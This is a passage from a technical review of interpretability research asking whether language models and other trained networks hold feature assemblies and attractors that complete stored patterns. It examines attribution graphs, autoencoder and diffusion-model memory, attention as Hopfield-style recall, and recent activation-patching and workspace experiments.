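These graphs also contain groups, but people make them. An attribution graph can have thousands of nodes even for a short prompt, so the researchers behind *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* made their graphs readable by merging features with similar roles into supernodes, such as one for features related to Texas. They then intervened on the features and supernodes in the original model to check the graph's predictions. If the Texas supernode does what its place in the graph suggests, replacing it with features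 for California should make the model answer Sacramento.

Grouping features by hand is slow. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes several days spent annotating the Dallas graph. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* reports that a language model can group features from written descriptions of them. For 97 of 100 two-step questions about capitals, the model produced a supernode for the intermediate step. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* instead uses fixed rules to group features by how they respond to a few test prompts about the concepts involved.

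All of these procedures group features that mean the same thing or play the same role. An assembly is defined by the connections among its members, and merging the Texas features into one node hides those connections. Suppose five Texas features each receive input from Dallas and promote Austin, but have no effect on one another. They would form a valid supernode, and replacing all five would change the answer, but they would not be an assembly. To test for an assembly, one would have to look inside the supernode for strong edges between Texas features in different layers.

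Unlike coactivation, attribution graphs show direction. An edge from Dallas to Texas means that the first concept helps activate the second, so the graph could show recruitment between concepts. To test whether the link goes both ways, researchers would need a second prompt that is about Texas but doesn't mention Dallas. If the Texas features don't activate the Dallas features in later layers on that prompt, the link is a one-way step in a circuit. Each graph also describes a single prompt, so researchers have to compare many graphs to see reuse.

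### Overlap between circuits

One way to compare the circuits for two tasks is to count the components they share. The count needs a control for the form of the question. Suppose the circuits for the capital of China and the currency of China have 40 latents each and share 25 of them. If the circuits for the capital of China and the currency of Brazil share 15, then only about 10 of the 25 have to do with China. The other 15 may just help the model complete a sentence about a country.

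Deng and colleagues found some overlap between groups that has little to do with function. They asked Gemma 2 2B for the biological class, order and family of 26 animals. An animal's group for the class question was generally contained in its group for the order question, which was contained in its group for the family question. Clustering the animals by the overlap between their family groups reproduced the classes very accurately, but made some notable mistakes with orders and families. Yet the model could not answer the questions reliably, and steering with these groups worked poorly. Similar animals share latents whether or not the model uses those latents to classify them.

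To show that a shared part serves the same function in two tasks, researchers have to ablate it and test both tasks. Even then, accuracy could drop because the ablation damaged the network generally. Ablating the groups for country facts lowered translation accuracy to 93 per cent, and Deng and colleagues think this may be because information about countries overlaps with information about languages. If so, ablating the France group should mostly harm translation into French. Failures spread evenly over all three languages would suggest general damage.

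Overlap can also understate reuse. Bolik and colleagues found that latents often drop out when a phrase gets longer, so two lists of active latents can differ even when the model represents the same object both times. High overlap is at most evidence of reuse, not of recruitment.

### What the weights can add

A latent's weights show what it could influence, independently of any particular text. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, describe a latent by two directions, the direction $e_i$ that the encoder reads and the direction $d_i$ that the decoder writes. They compare both with the model's own vectors for each token $t$:

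$$\text{recognises } t:\ e_i\cdot E_t \qquad\qquad \text{promotes } t:\ d_i\cdot U_t$$

$E_t$ is the vector that represents the token when the model reads it, and $U_t$ is the vector the model uses to score the token as the next word. $d_i$ is normalised before the second comparison. A latent counts as semantic if its highest-scoring tokens form a coherent cluster, such as variants of "trust" and "distrust". In Gemma 2 2B, an average of about 24 per cent of latents per layer passed this test for the tokens they promote, with the highest shares in the first and last layers.

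Liu and Deng checked the predictions by removing single latents from two larger models. They compared removing a semantic latent with removing another latent that was active at the same place and contributed a similar amount. Removing the semantic latent changed the predicted token's score more in 88 to 100 per cent of the pairs, depending on the layer and model. The typical change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for the semantic latent and at most 0.13 for the other.

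This method could determine what the relation groups do. If the members of the "language" group all promote names of languages, they have a joint effect because their contributions add up in the same output. They would then fit Buzsáki's definition of an assembly, with the output layer as the reader. Liu and Deng also measure how a latent affects attention in the next layer, both which tokens a token attends to and how strongly later tokens attend to it. These effects are worth examining in any group, because attention could carry the group's influence from one token to another.

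To find connections between latents, one can compare what one writes with what another reads. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) separates such a connection into a part that depends on the text and a part that doesn't. For a latent $i$ in one layer and a latent $j$ in a later one, the direct contribution is

$$z_i\,(d_i\cdot e_j)$$

where $z_i$ is the activity of the first latent on the current text. The product in brackets depends only on weights and can be computed for every pair. If the Beijing latent has an activity of 5 and the product is 0.3, it adds 1.5 to the input of the yuan latent, which is enough to activate it if its threshold is 1.

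If excitation binds an assembly together, this product should be positive both from Beijing to the yuan and from the yuan to Beijing, not just in one direction as in a currency circuit. The method omits influences that pass through other latents or through attention. It also requires transcoders, because two SAE latents that read the same feature at different layers would have a large product even without any computation between them.

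Parameter decomposition goes further and drops the list of latents altogether. It tries to write all the weights of a network, $\theta$, as a sum of components,

$$\theta=\sum_c P_c$$

so that each component is simple and only a few are needed for any one input. The components are pieces of the network's machinery instead of patterns in its activity. A feature that merely stays in the residual stream needs no weights to keep it there, so a chain of copies should not produce a component at every layer. There would be components that write the China feature and components that use it, but none for the layers in which nothing happens to it.

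For the same reason, parameter decomposition could miss a group that shares a topic but has no connections, which would be the right result. It might also divide a real assembly. Consider a layer that writes the yuan direction $y$ whenever it reads the Beijing direction $b$, and the reverse:

$$W = y\,b^{\mathsf T} + b\,y^{\mathsf T}$$

The simplest components are the two separate products, one for each direction of influence. Each is needed only when its own input is present, so a method that selects for few, simple components may keep them separate. An analyst would then find two components and have to notice that each one's output is the other's input. Because a transformer's layers have separate weights, an assembly that spans ten layers could appear as twenty such components.

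## Which trained networks have been shown to complete stored patterns?

Deng and colleagues' experiments left recruitment untested. Completion is easier to test in a network that can start from a damaged pattern and run repeatedly on its own output. The clearest results come from autoencoders, networks that learn to output a copy of their input. (Sparse autoencoders are one kind.)

### How to test for an attractor

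Let $f$ be the function that an autoencoder computes in one pass. A picture $x^*$ is a fixed point if $f(x^*)=x^*$, so an autoencoder that copies its training pictures perfectly has a fixed point at each of them. These fixed points alone don't amount to memory, because a network that copied every input would have fixed points everywhere and would return a damaged picture unchanged.

An attractor must also draw in nearby inputs. Whether a fixed point does so depends on the Jacobian $J$, a table of the slopes $J_{ij}=\partial f_i/\partial x_j$, each of which gives the change in output $i$ for a small change in input $j$. If the picture has a small error $\delta$, then after $n$ passes

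$$f^n(x^*+\delta)\approx x^*+J^n\delta$$

The error shrinks toward zero if every eigenvalue of $J$ is below 1 in absolute value. The eigenvalues are the factors by which $J$ multiplies errors in certain directions. With a single input and output, $J$ is the slope. A slope of 0.5 reduces an error of 0.2 to 0.1 and then to 0.05, while a slope of 1.5 increases it to 0.3 and then to 0.45.

Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2019), in *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory*, applied this test to an autoencoder they had trained on 500 small photographs until it copied them almost exactly. All 500 photographs were attractors. The eigenvalues only describe very small errors, so the researchers also covered parts of the photographs with noise or coloured squares and ran the network repeatedly. It often recovered the original, and did so far more often than chance even when half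 the picture was corrupted. Some damaged photographs led to a different training photograph with similar content.

The researchers also started from 40,000 new photographs and 20,000 images of random noise, and found no attractors other than the training photographs. A second autoencoder stored 2,000 handwritten digits, and a third stored 1,000 black-and-white photographs. The one for digits copied new digits well in one pass, so its stored patterns showed only when repeated passes turned the new digits into digits from the training set.

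### Why training produces attractors

The number of examples that become attractors depends heavily on the training method. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks with 11 hidden layers on 100 photographs, using several activation functions. The table gives the range across the activation functions for which training succeeded.

| Training method | Photographs stored as attractors, out of 100 |
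|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 5–34 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 2–23 |
| Adam | 14–100 |
| RMSprop | 49–100 |

Adam and RMSprop adjust the step size separately for each weight. Plain gradient descent, which uses one step size for all weights, does create attractors, but most of the training photographs in these networks did not become attractors. Larger networks stored more of their training images. An autoencoder with 512 units per layer, trained on 100 handwritten digits, stored none of them with one hidden layer, 12 with six hidden layers and 99 with 31.

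For a single training example, Radhakrishnan and colleagues could calculate the result. They considered a network with one hidden layer whose units all start with the same weights, aligned with the example. After training, the largest eigenvalue at the example is

$$\lambda=\frac{v\,\phi'(v)}{\phi(v)}$$

where $\phi$ is the activation function and $v$ is the summed input to each hidden unit. With two hidden units, an S-shaped activation function (the sigmoid) and starting values of 1, training leads to $v\approx 0.93$ and $\lambda\approx 0.26$, so each pass removes about three-quarters of a small error. Other weights would copy the example just as well without storing it. With $v=-3$, for instance, the eigenvalue would be about −2.9, and small errors would grow. So an exact copy doesn't guarantee an attractor, and which solution the network reaches depends on training. Jiang and Pehlevan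 (2020), in *Associative Memory in Iterated Overparameterized Sigmoid Autoencoders*, extended the theory to several examples, but only for extremely wide networks and under certain conditions.

Gradient descent can even produce Hopfield's weights. Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, considers a simple setting with binary variables in which the scores for each variable's possible values are linear functions of the other variables. Suppose that training adjusts the weights so that each unit's state in pattern $\mu$ becomes more probable given the others, and that this probability is $P_i^\mu = 1/(1+e^{-\xi_i^\mu h_i^\mu})$, where $h_i^\mu=\sum_j W_{ij}\xi_j^\mu$. One step of gradient descent then changes the weights by

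$$\Delta W_{ij}=\eta\sum_\mu (1-P_i^\mu)\,\xi_i^\mu\,\xi_j^\mu$$

If all weights start at zero, every $P_i^\mu$ is one half, and the first step gives Hopfield's weights, up to a scale factor. In later steps, patterns the network already predicts well contribute less to the weight changes. The rule looks Hebbian here because each unit's target is its own state in the pattern, whereas a language model's hidden units have no such targets.

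The same kind of training can store sequences. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network to turn each of 389 frames of the film *Steamboat Willie* into the next one, and the last into the first. Starting from random noise, the network reproduced the whole sequence. This resembles Hebb's phase sequence, in which one assembly activates the next. Images can also be stored in a smaller network as a sequence than as separate patterns. A network with a single hidden layer of 512 units stored all 100 handwritten digits as one sequence, probably because errors can grow at some steps as long as they shrink over the whole cycle.

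### Attractors in compressed codes

Many autoencoders compress their input into a short code and rebuild the input from it. In *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models*, Fumero, Moschella and colleagues (2025) looked for attractors among these codes by repeatedly decoding a code into an image and encoding the image again. They trained 30 autoencoders on three sets of small images, with codes of 2 to 512 dimensions. When the code had at most 16 dimensions, the attractors tended to resemble training images. With longer codes, the attractors resembled training images less, and the networks reconstructed new images better. Among networks with 128-dimensional codes, those trained on fewer images also had attractors closer to their training images.

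The eigenvalue test can give a false positive. At the start of training, one of these networks drew all inputs to a single attractor, though the number of attractors increased as training went on. The single attractor passes the test, but it stores nothing about the inputs because every cue leads to it. To show that a network has memory, one must therefore also show that different cues lead to different attractors.

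### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. To generate a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, so it runs repeatedly on its own output in normal use. Pham, Raya and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization to Generalization*, treat this process as an attempt to recall a training image. If the model has learned to denoise its $K$ training images $\xi^\mu$ perfectly, it moves downhill on an energy of the form

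$$E(x)=-\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{\mu=1}^{K}\exp\!\big(-\beta\,\lVert x-\xi^\mu\rVert^2\big)$$

where $\beta$ is large when there is little noise. Each training image then has its own low point. At smaller $\beta$, two similar images can share one low point between them. This is a spurious state, an attractor that corresponds to no training image.

To see whether real diffusion models behave this way, Pham and colleagues trained them on subsets of 38 sizes from each of four image sets, the smallest containing two images. They then had each model generate four times as many images as it was trained on. They called a generated image memorised if it closely matched a training image, and spurious if it matched another generated image but no training image. They called the rest generalised.

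Models trained on little data mostly reproduced their training images. As the data increased, memorised images became rarer and generalised ones more common, and spurious images peaked briefly in between. One spurious image showed a shirt with a single sleeve, although the training shirts had two sleeves or none. According to Pham's thesis, larger networks could memorise more images before this change began.

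Pham and colleagues also tested completion directly by adding noise to generated images and measuring how much the model could remove and still return to the same image. It could remove the most noise from memorised images, somewhat less from spurious ones and far less from generalised ones. Generalised images lie on a nearly flat surface of low energy, so the model could settle on any of many slightly different images nearby. In a toy version with training points on a circle, the model had separate attractors when trained on two points, but a continuous ring of low-energy states when trained on 1,000.

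*Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025) describes diffusion models as associative memories when data are scarce and as generative models when data are plentiful. Training time also matters. According to *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025), a model large enough to memorise its data first learns to generate good new images and starts copying its training images only if training continues. Marion and Wu (2026) argue in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* that it is still unclear how the proposed explanations for generalisation interact.

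Diffusion models for text change in a similar way. *Language Diffusion Models are Associative Memories Capable of Retrieving Unseen Data* (2026) reports that as the training set grew, these models recovered corrupted tokens in training sequences less reliably, until the recovery rate was the same as for sequences they had never seen. A model can therefore complete a pattern it has not stored, so filling in missing information doesn't by itself show that a language model has recalled a stored group.

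### Language models that repeat their layers

Looped language models run the same layers several times, and their internal states often settle as the loop repeats. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) proves that when the repeated block as a whole reaches a fixed point, each layer inside it does too. Different layers can have different fixed points, so the activity goes through the same cycle of states on every pass. *Solve the Loop* (2026) cites evidence that the vast majority of tokens eventually converge, and proposes a model that iterates until its state has almost stopped changing.

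*Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) reports that tokens in Huginn, a looped model, converge after different numbers of passes. It counts a token as converged once its state changes by less than 2 per cent on every further pass. Tokens later in the sequence sometimes converged before earlier ones, and a token's position was only weakly related to how many passes it needed (correlation 0.14).

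Convergence is much weaker evidence than completion, however, because many looped models receive the text again on every pass. Consider a loop that halves its state and adds the input:

$$h\leftarrow \tfrac12 h + x$$

The loop settles at $h=2x$ from any starting state, so it has a stable fixed point for every input. If the full pattern is $(1,1,1)$ and the cue is $(1,0,0)$, the loop settles at $(2,0,0)$, and the two missing units stay off. The fixed point is only the input doubled, so the loop has stored no pattern.

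In other descriptions, the text only sets the starting state, as the cue does in a Hopfield network. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) analyses a loop of this form and interprets its fixed points as the completion of reasoning. "Completion" here means that the reasoning has finished, which doesn't imply that the model has filled in a missing part of a pattern. To test for pattern completion, one could let a looped model settle, remove some features from its state, and check whether further passes restore them when the text alone would not.

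### Attention as one step of recall

Ordinary transformers also contain a step that resembles recall. Ramsauer and colleagues made the connection in 2020, using a modern version of the Hopfield network. A classical Hopfield network adds up its stored patterns, weighting each by its overlap with the current state. The modern version weights each pattern by the exponential of the overlap, which gives the best match a larger share of the total weight. If a cue has an overlap of 6 with one pattern and 2 with each of ten others, the classical weights are 6 for the best match and 20 for the others combined, while the exponential weights are about 403 and 74.

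One can derive the link to attention from the energy that Pham and colleagues use for diffusion models. Its slope is

$$\nabla E(x)=2\Big(x-\sum_\mu p_\mu\,\xi^\mu\Big),\qquad p_\mu=\frac{\exp(-\beta\lVert x-\xi^\mu\rVert^2)}{\sum_\nu \exp(-\beta\lVert x-\xi^\nu\rVert^2)}$$

A downhill step of size one half replaces $x$ with the weighted average of the stored patterns. If all patterns have the same length, the weights depend only on their overlap with $x$, and the update becomes

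$$x\leftarrow\sum_\mu p_\mu\,\xi^\mu,\qquad p_\mu\propto\exp(2\beta\,\xi^\mu\cdot x)$$

In attention, each token has a key and a value, and the current token has a query $q$. The output is

$$\sum_\mu a_\mu\,v_\mu,\qquad a_\mu\propto\exp\!\big(k_\mu\cdot q/\sqrt d\big)$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions in a key. The two expressions are the same if the query is the current state, the keys and values are both the stored patterns, and $2\beta=1/\sqrt d$.

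For the eight-unit patterns A and B from the Hopfield example, a cue with units 1 and 2 on and the rest unknown has an overlap of 2 with A and 0 with B. With $2\beta=1$, one update is enough to give A a weight of 88 per cent, and a second raises it to 99.8 per cent. With $2\beta=0.2$, repeated updates lead to an equal mixture of A and B, so the network recalls neither.

The comparison with attention has three important limits.

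- **The stored patterns come from the text.** The keys and values belong to tokens in the current context. Attention can retrieve information about Beijing from an earlier mention of the city, but this doesn't show that the weights store a China group. Dury (2026), in *Predictive Associative Memory*, likewise sees the connection as useful for understanding memory within a sequence, and notes that such networks store each pattern as an isolated attractor with no links to the others.
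- **A layer normally takes only one step.** The next layer has different weights and computes new keys, so it does not continue the same recall. One step can complete a pattern if the best match is clear, but it doesn't show that the result is stable.
- **Keys and values differ.** A transformer computes queries, keys and values with separate learned matrices. A token's key might help later tokens find the name of a country, while its value carries the name of the capital. The output is then not a repaired version of the query, and using it as the next query need not bring it closer to any key.

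### Does an attractor for one picture represent a concept?

Gradient training can therefore create attractors, and in autoencoders these can complete a stored picture from a damaged copy. But an attractor for a single training picture is not a reusable group for a concept. Hebb's dog assembly should become active for many different dogs, whereas the autoencoder's attractor for a photograph of a dog on a sofa specifies every pixel, so it restores the sofa and the lighting along with that particular dog. Repeated passes through the autoencoder would also recover only one stored photograph at a time, while a concept has to combine with others.

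The attractors of a large image model are more reusable but don't look like concepts. Fumero and colleagues found attractors in the autoencoder of the image generator Stable Diffusion by applying it repeatedly to 4,096 random codes. A separate algorithm could rebuild images from six varied datasets by adding up a few of these attractors, more accurately than with random perpendicular directions. But the decoded attractors showed textures and geometric shapes with no recognisable meaning.

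At a stored photograph, all eigenvalues of the network's Jacobian are below 1, so the network corrects small errors in every direction. A reusable group of units for dogs should instead correct errors only in the dog's features and let the background vary. The eigenvalues would be well below 1 in the directions of the dog's features and close to 1 in the others, whether the dog was on a sofa, on a beach or in snow.

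## Do language models complete a group of features from part of it?

A language model's ability to complete text doesn't show that it completes groups of features. A model can get from the word "Beijing" to the word "yuan" without a Beijing feature activating a yuan feature, so a test of completion has to activate some members of a group directly. The closest experiments show that models can correct small disturbances, that they settle abruptly on one of two concepts, and that one part of a concept's representation can sometimes activate another. None of them measures how many missing members of a group return.

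Salehjahromi, Zadegan and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, compare memory in brains and language models and use "pattern completion" for both, because in each case incomplete input leads to a fuller representation. They add that a person reconstructs an event, whereas a model may answer from statistical associations. This definition is too broad to identify the completion of a group of features, because it would also cover looking up "China" in a printed table of currencies and finding "yuan", although the table has no groups to complete.

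### Prompts that converge

Chytas and Singh (2026), in *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, argue that language models have an attractor for each concept. They gave Llama 3.1 8B seven prompts about each of four fictional worlds, including *The Lord of the Rings* and *Star Wars*. "Who is Gandalf the Grey?" and "What is the significance of Mount Doom?" share few words, but by layer 24 the model's states for them were close together and well away from the states for the other worlds. Prompts about programming languages formed the clearest clusters at layer 19, and prompts about literature at layer 18. Chytas and Singh call each cluster an attractor and estimate its position by averaging the states in it.

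These averages contain information that the prompts didn't mention. When Chytas and Singh applied the model's output layer to the average for *The Lord of the Rings*, the top tokens included "Tolkien" and "Auckland" (the films were shot in New Zealand). The average for *Harry Potter* gave the pound sign. This may be completion, or the names in the prompts could have activated each of these associations separately.

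To support the idea of an attractor, Chytas and Singh fitted a simple map to each concept. If $h_0(p)$ is the state for prompt $p$ before the first layer and $h_\ell(p)$ the state at the layer where the prompts converge, they looked for a matrix $M$, a vector $t$ and a number of repetitions $n$ such that

$$\phi(V)=MV+t,\qquad \phi^{\,n}\big(h_0(p)\big)\approx h_\ell(p),\qquad \lVert M\rVert<1$$

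The last condition means that $M$ shrinks every vector, so $\phi$ is a contraction and brings any two states closer together each time it is applied. With repeated application, every starting state converges to the same point, $V^*=(I-M)^{-1}t$.

The condition $\lVert M\rVert<1$ guarantees that the fitted map has an attractor, whether or not the model has one. Suppose states had one dimension, and two prompts started at 0 and 10 and reached 4 and 6 by layer 24. The map $\phi(V)=0.2V+4$ reproduces this in one step and has an attractor at 5. It would fit just as well if layer 25 then doubled the differences between states. The fit describes how different prompts approach one another by layer 24, whereas an attractor is defined by what happens to a state after a disturbance. The model also never applies $\phi$ again, because its later layers have different weights.

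Chytas and Singh also needed a separate map for each concept, because a contraction has only one attractor and so one map could not work for all four worlds. The analyst therefore has to know which world a prompt belongs to before choosing the map. In a Hopfield network, one set of weights stores all the patterns, and the cue determines which one the network recalls.

Chytas and Singh subtracted the average state for toxic text at layer 16 to make the model's output less toxic, and added the average state for a programming language at layer 19 to make the model translate code into that language. They scored the resulting text but did not measure whether the model's state moved back toward where it had been before the change.

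Two of their results suggest that the state often does not move back. In one, they disturbed the average state for a sample text to make the model generate more varied training data. Small models trained on these data did better than models trained on data from ordinary random sampling. The method could not work if later layers erased the disturbance. In the other, they represented an arithmetic operation by the average state over worked examples and added it to a prompt containing only a number. For subtracting 2 from three-digit numbers, the average over three-digit examples gave the right answer 43 per cent of the time, the average over two-digit examples 27 per cent, and the average over both kinds 19 per cent. If later layers had moved the mixed state to either of the two specific ones, it should have scored at least about 27 per cent.

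Chytas and Singh also cite work by Wang and colleagues on repeated paraphrasing. When a model paraphrases a sentence, then paraphrases the result, and so on, the texts tend to end up alternating between two versions. This is a cyclic attractor, but the loop runs through the text, outside the network. If the model always picks the most probable token and the texts stay short, some repetition is inevitable because there are only finitely many short texts, so the informative result is that the cycle has only two steps. This doesn't test completion, because each paraphrase states the whole meaning of the one before it and leaves nothing for the model to restore. To test completion, one could delete a detail, such as the word "early" in "The shop closed early", and check whether it returns in later paraphrases.

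### Stable regions in the residual stream

A better test of error correction comes from Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*. They recorded a model's states $A$ and $B$ for two prompts, after the first layer and at the last token. They then ran the first prompt again, replaced $A$ with a mixture of the two states, and measured how far the final-layer state moved:

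$$d(\alpha)=\big\lVert F(A)-F\big(A+\alpha(B-A)\big)\big\rVert$$

$F$ stands for all the layers after the first, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 (pure $A$) to 1 (pure $B$). If these layers passed on disturbances in proportion to their size, $d$ would rise in a straight line as $\alpha$ increased.

Between "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same phrase ending in "was in", the final state hardly changed at first, jumped somewhere in the middle, and then hardly changed again. Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts stable regions. Between prompts with nearly the same meaning, such as a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust", the final state changed at an almost constant rate. They take this to mean that both prompts lie in one region.

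They repeated the experiment with 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Models with random weights gave nearly straight lines, and the jump became sharper with more training and in larger models. So training makes a network less sensitive to small errors in these states. They saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma, the family in which Deng and colleagues found their groups.

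Stability of this kind doesn't require any feature to activate another. Suppose that state $A$ consists of ten features with a strength of 1, and state $B$ of ten others. Moving 30 per cent of the way to $B$ weakens all ten of $A$'s features to 0.7 and adds $B$'s at 0.3. If later layers treat each feature separately, raising anything above 0.5 to 1 and lowering anything below it to 0, they restore $A$ exactly, and the output jumps at the midpoint. A partial cue would instead leave out some of $A$'s features. If an experimenter set seven of them to zero and left three at full strength, the same layers would leave the seven at zero.

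The experiment also leaves the earlier tokens unchanged, so later layers can use attention to recover information from them. In addition, Janiak and colleagues measured the final state as a whole. They did find that hundreds or thousands of neurons' gates, which control how much of a neuron's output gets through, change sign between $A$ and $B$, even though the output jumps only once. But they compared the gates only at $A$ and $B$. If most gates changed sign at the same value of $\alpha$ where the output jumps, this would suggest the neurons switch together.

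### Restoring part of a damaged run

Causal tracing looks more like completion, because it damages the input and then restores part of the model's activity. Meng and colleagues developed it to study how models recall facts. The first run records the model's states on a sentence such as "The currency of China is". The second adds random noise to the vectors for "China" so that the model no longer predicts "yuan". The third repeats the noisy run but restores the recorded state at one token and layer. If the probability of "yuan" were 95 per cent in the normal run, 5 per cent with noise and 60 per cent after the restoration, restoring that state would have raised the probability by 55 percentage points.

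According to Salehjahromi and colleagues, Meng and colleagues found two sites that matter, an early one in the middle MLP layers while the model processes the subject and a later one that involves attention near the end of the sentence. Salehjahromi and colleagues caution that a component with a strong effect does not necessarily store a fact, since it may be one step in a distributed process.

Putting back the whole vector at a token restores every active member of a group at once, so this repair does not test whether the model can complete the group from part of it. If the model recovers the answer, that shows the rest of the model can use the complete state. The method could test completion if researchers put back only the components along three members' directions and then measured whether the other members became active in later layers, where the noisy input alone would not activate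 them.

Self-repair is the opposite case, in which an experimenter removes a component and the model's output changes less than expected because later components make up for part of the loss. An assembly could produce this effect by reactivating a missing member. So could a backup route that does the same job with other features, or the normalisation step in each layer, which divides the stream by its length before the layer reads it. For example, if the stream consists of two perpendicular parts with lengths 3 and 4, its total length is 5, and the layer reads the second part as 4/5, or 0.8. Removing the first part reduces the total length to 4 and raises the second part's value to 1, so the second part seems to respond to the loss even though nothing has activated it.

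An unchanged output is therefore weak evidence that the internal pattern has recovered. Testing for recruitment still requires checking whether the ablated feature reappears in a later layer. The ablation should affect only one layer, because a feature removed at every layer cannot reappear.

### A sudden choice between two concepts

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic measured abrupt changes inside a model more directly in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). According to global workspace theory, an idea from neuroscience, specialised processes in the brain share information through a common workspace that many other processes can read. The researchers looked for something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by finding representations that the model is disposed to put into words.

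Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ affects the final layer at that token and later ones $t'$, averaged over a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb E\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the matrix that scores output tokens gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Pushing the model's activity along the "France" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to say "France" now or later. Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for the states built from a few of these directions, usually at most 25. The J-space accounts for no more than 10 per cent of the variance in the model's activity.

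To see how the model handles ambiguous input, they replaced a country's name in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" with a mixture of the input vectors for two countries. They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, and varied the share $\alpha$ of country A from 0 to 1. At each layer they measured where the state lay on the line between the states for the two pure cases:

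$$s(\alpha)=\frac{\big(h(\alpha)-h(0)\big)\cdot\big(h(1)-h(0)\big)}{\lVert h(1)-h(0)\rVert^2}$$

In early layers, $s$ rose roughly in proportion to $\alpha$. From about 38 per cent of the way through the network onwards, $s$ stayed near 0 or 1 and switched abruptly between them as $\alpha$ increased. For the most ambiguous mixtures, the states fell into two clusters, with the model leaning towards one country in some sentences and towards the other in the rest. The clusters were especially distinct within the J-space.

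In brains, an abrupt change like this is part of what workspace theorists call ignition. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), who helped to develop the neuronal version of workspace theory, describe ignition in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* as a sudden, self-amplifying change about 250 milliseconds after a stimulus, which also amplifies the circuits that first detected it. Within a single pass of a transformer, later layers can't amplify earlier ones. Dehaene and Naccache write that ignition in the model "remains to be fully demonstrated". They propose showing a model an image at increasing contrast and checking whether the J-space responds only above a threshold, while earlier layers respond more strongly as the contrast rises. They also suggest repeating a stimulus exactly at the threshold, where brains respond fully on some trials and weakly on others. A single pass gives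 the same result every time for the same input, so in a language model the variation has to come from something else, such as the surrounding sentence.

The mixture experiment is good evidence that middle layers turn a graded input into a nearly all-or-none choice, but it isn't evidence that features of the chosen country activate one another. As in the stable-region experiments, the mixture contains a weakened version of everything the country's name provides, so each feature could cross its own threshold independently. Alternatively, the features of France may suppress those of China, like the rival assemblies that Wagner-Carena and colleagues found in mice.

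The measure $s$ can also overstate how much of a pattern has switched. Suppose the states for France and China differ in ten perpendicular features, one by 10 units and the other nine by 1 unit each. The squared distance between the states is 100 + 9 = 109. If only the large feature switches to France, $s$ is 100/109, or about 0.92, even though nine of the ten features are unchanged.

### Related words that have not appeared yet

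Another experiment in the same paper looks even more like completion. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model comma-separated lists of 80 words. After the model had read only "shark", the strongest tokens in the lens included "whale", "fish", "ocean" and "submarine". When all the words belonged to one category, nearly the whole list was present within the first few items, including words the model had not yet read. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read were present at any comma, and only one or two at any single layer.

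They interpret the many animal words together as a sign that the model is representing the shared category "animals". If so, there may be only one active feature. Suppose the lens direction for each animal has an overlap of 0.7 with a general animal direction. A state that contains only the general feature, at a strength of 1, then gives a reading of 0.7 for all 80 animals on the list, even though none has activated another. To test whether "shark" activates "whale", one would have to remove the general direction from the readings and check what remains.

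The counting method also makes the list look more complete. A word counted as present if it ranked among the top 25 tokens at any layer in the middle part of the network, so the 80 words need not have been present together at any one layer. The analysis used 25 evenly spaced layers, about 14 of them in this part, which gave about 350 places where one of the 80 words could appear.

When the list changed from animals to colours, the animal words soon disappeared from the top ranks. The colour group could have suppressed the animal group. But ranks are relative, so the animal words would also have dropped if the colour words became more active and the animal words stayed as they were.

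Words stayed present for a long time while the category remained the same, but this isn't evidence of mutual support either, because attention could return to the earlier words at every comma.

### One part of a concept activating another

The closest evidence of recruitment comes from experiments by Gurnee and colleagues, who wanted to know which part of a concept's representation controls the model's output. They split the representation into the combination of lens directions that best matched it and the remainder.

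In one task, the model thought of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then named it. The researchers swapped part of the item's representation for the same part of another item's and counted how often the new item entered the model's top five answers. In another task, the model answered questions that require an unstated intermediate step, such as identifying China from a description before giving a fact about it. The researchers swapped the intermediate concept and counted how often the matching answer became the model's first choice. They then repeated the swaps of the leftover part while holding the relevant lens readings at their normal values in every layer, so that later layers could not write the new concept into the J-space.

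| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| The lens directions of the two concepts | 88% | 60% |
| The J-space part of the representation | 59% | 61% |
| The leftover part | 5% | 28% |
| The leftover part, with the J-space readings held fixed | 0% | 6% |

In the two-step questions, swapping the leftover part changed the answer 28 per cent of the time, but only 6 per cent of the time when the J-space was held fixed. The swap probably caused later layers to write the new concept into the J-space, which then changed the answer. If so, activating one part of a representation activated another part while the text stayed the same. This meets the definition of recruitment if we treat the two parts as members of a group.

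However, the leftover part is a blend of everything outside the J-space, so the result doesn't show which features activated which. The evidence for recruitment is a change in the answer, not a count of the features that became active. Some of the effect may also come from overlap. Each layer has its own lens directions, so a vector perpendicular to one layer's "France" direction may have a positive reading along the next layer's "France" direction, even if the stream carries the vector forward unchanged. Holding the readings fixed would remove this overlap effect along with any real recruitment.

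The size of the effect is also hard to interpret. In the two-step task, the leftover part made up 85 to 90 per cent of the representation's variance, so it should easily have completed an assembly, yet swapping it usually failed to change the answer. But the swap left the J-space part of the original concept in place, and this conflicted with the cue. When the researchers swapped the leftover part of China for that of France, the model received most of France's representation together with the most influential part of China's. Testing the cue in a neutral text would avoid this conflict.

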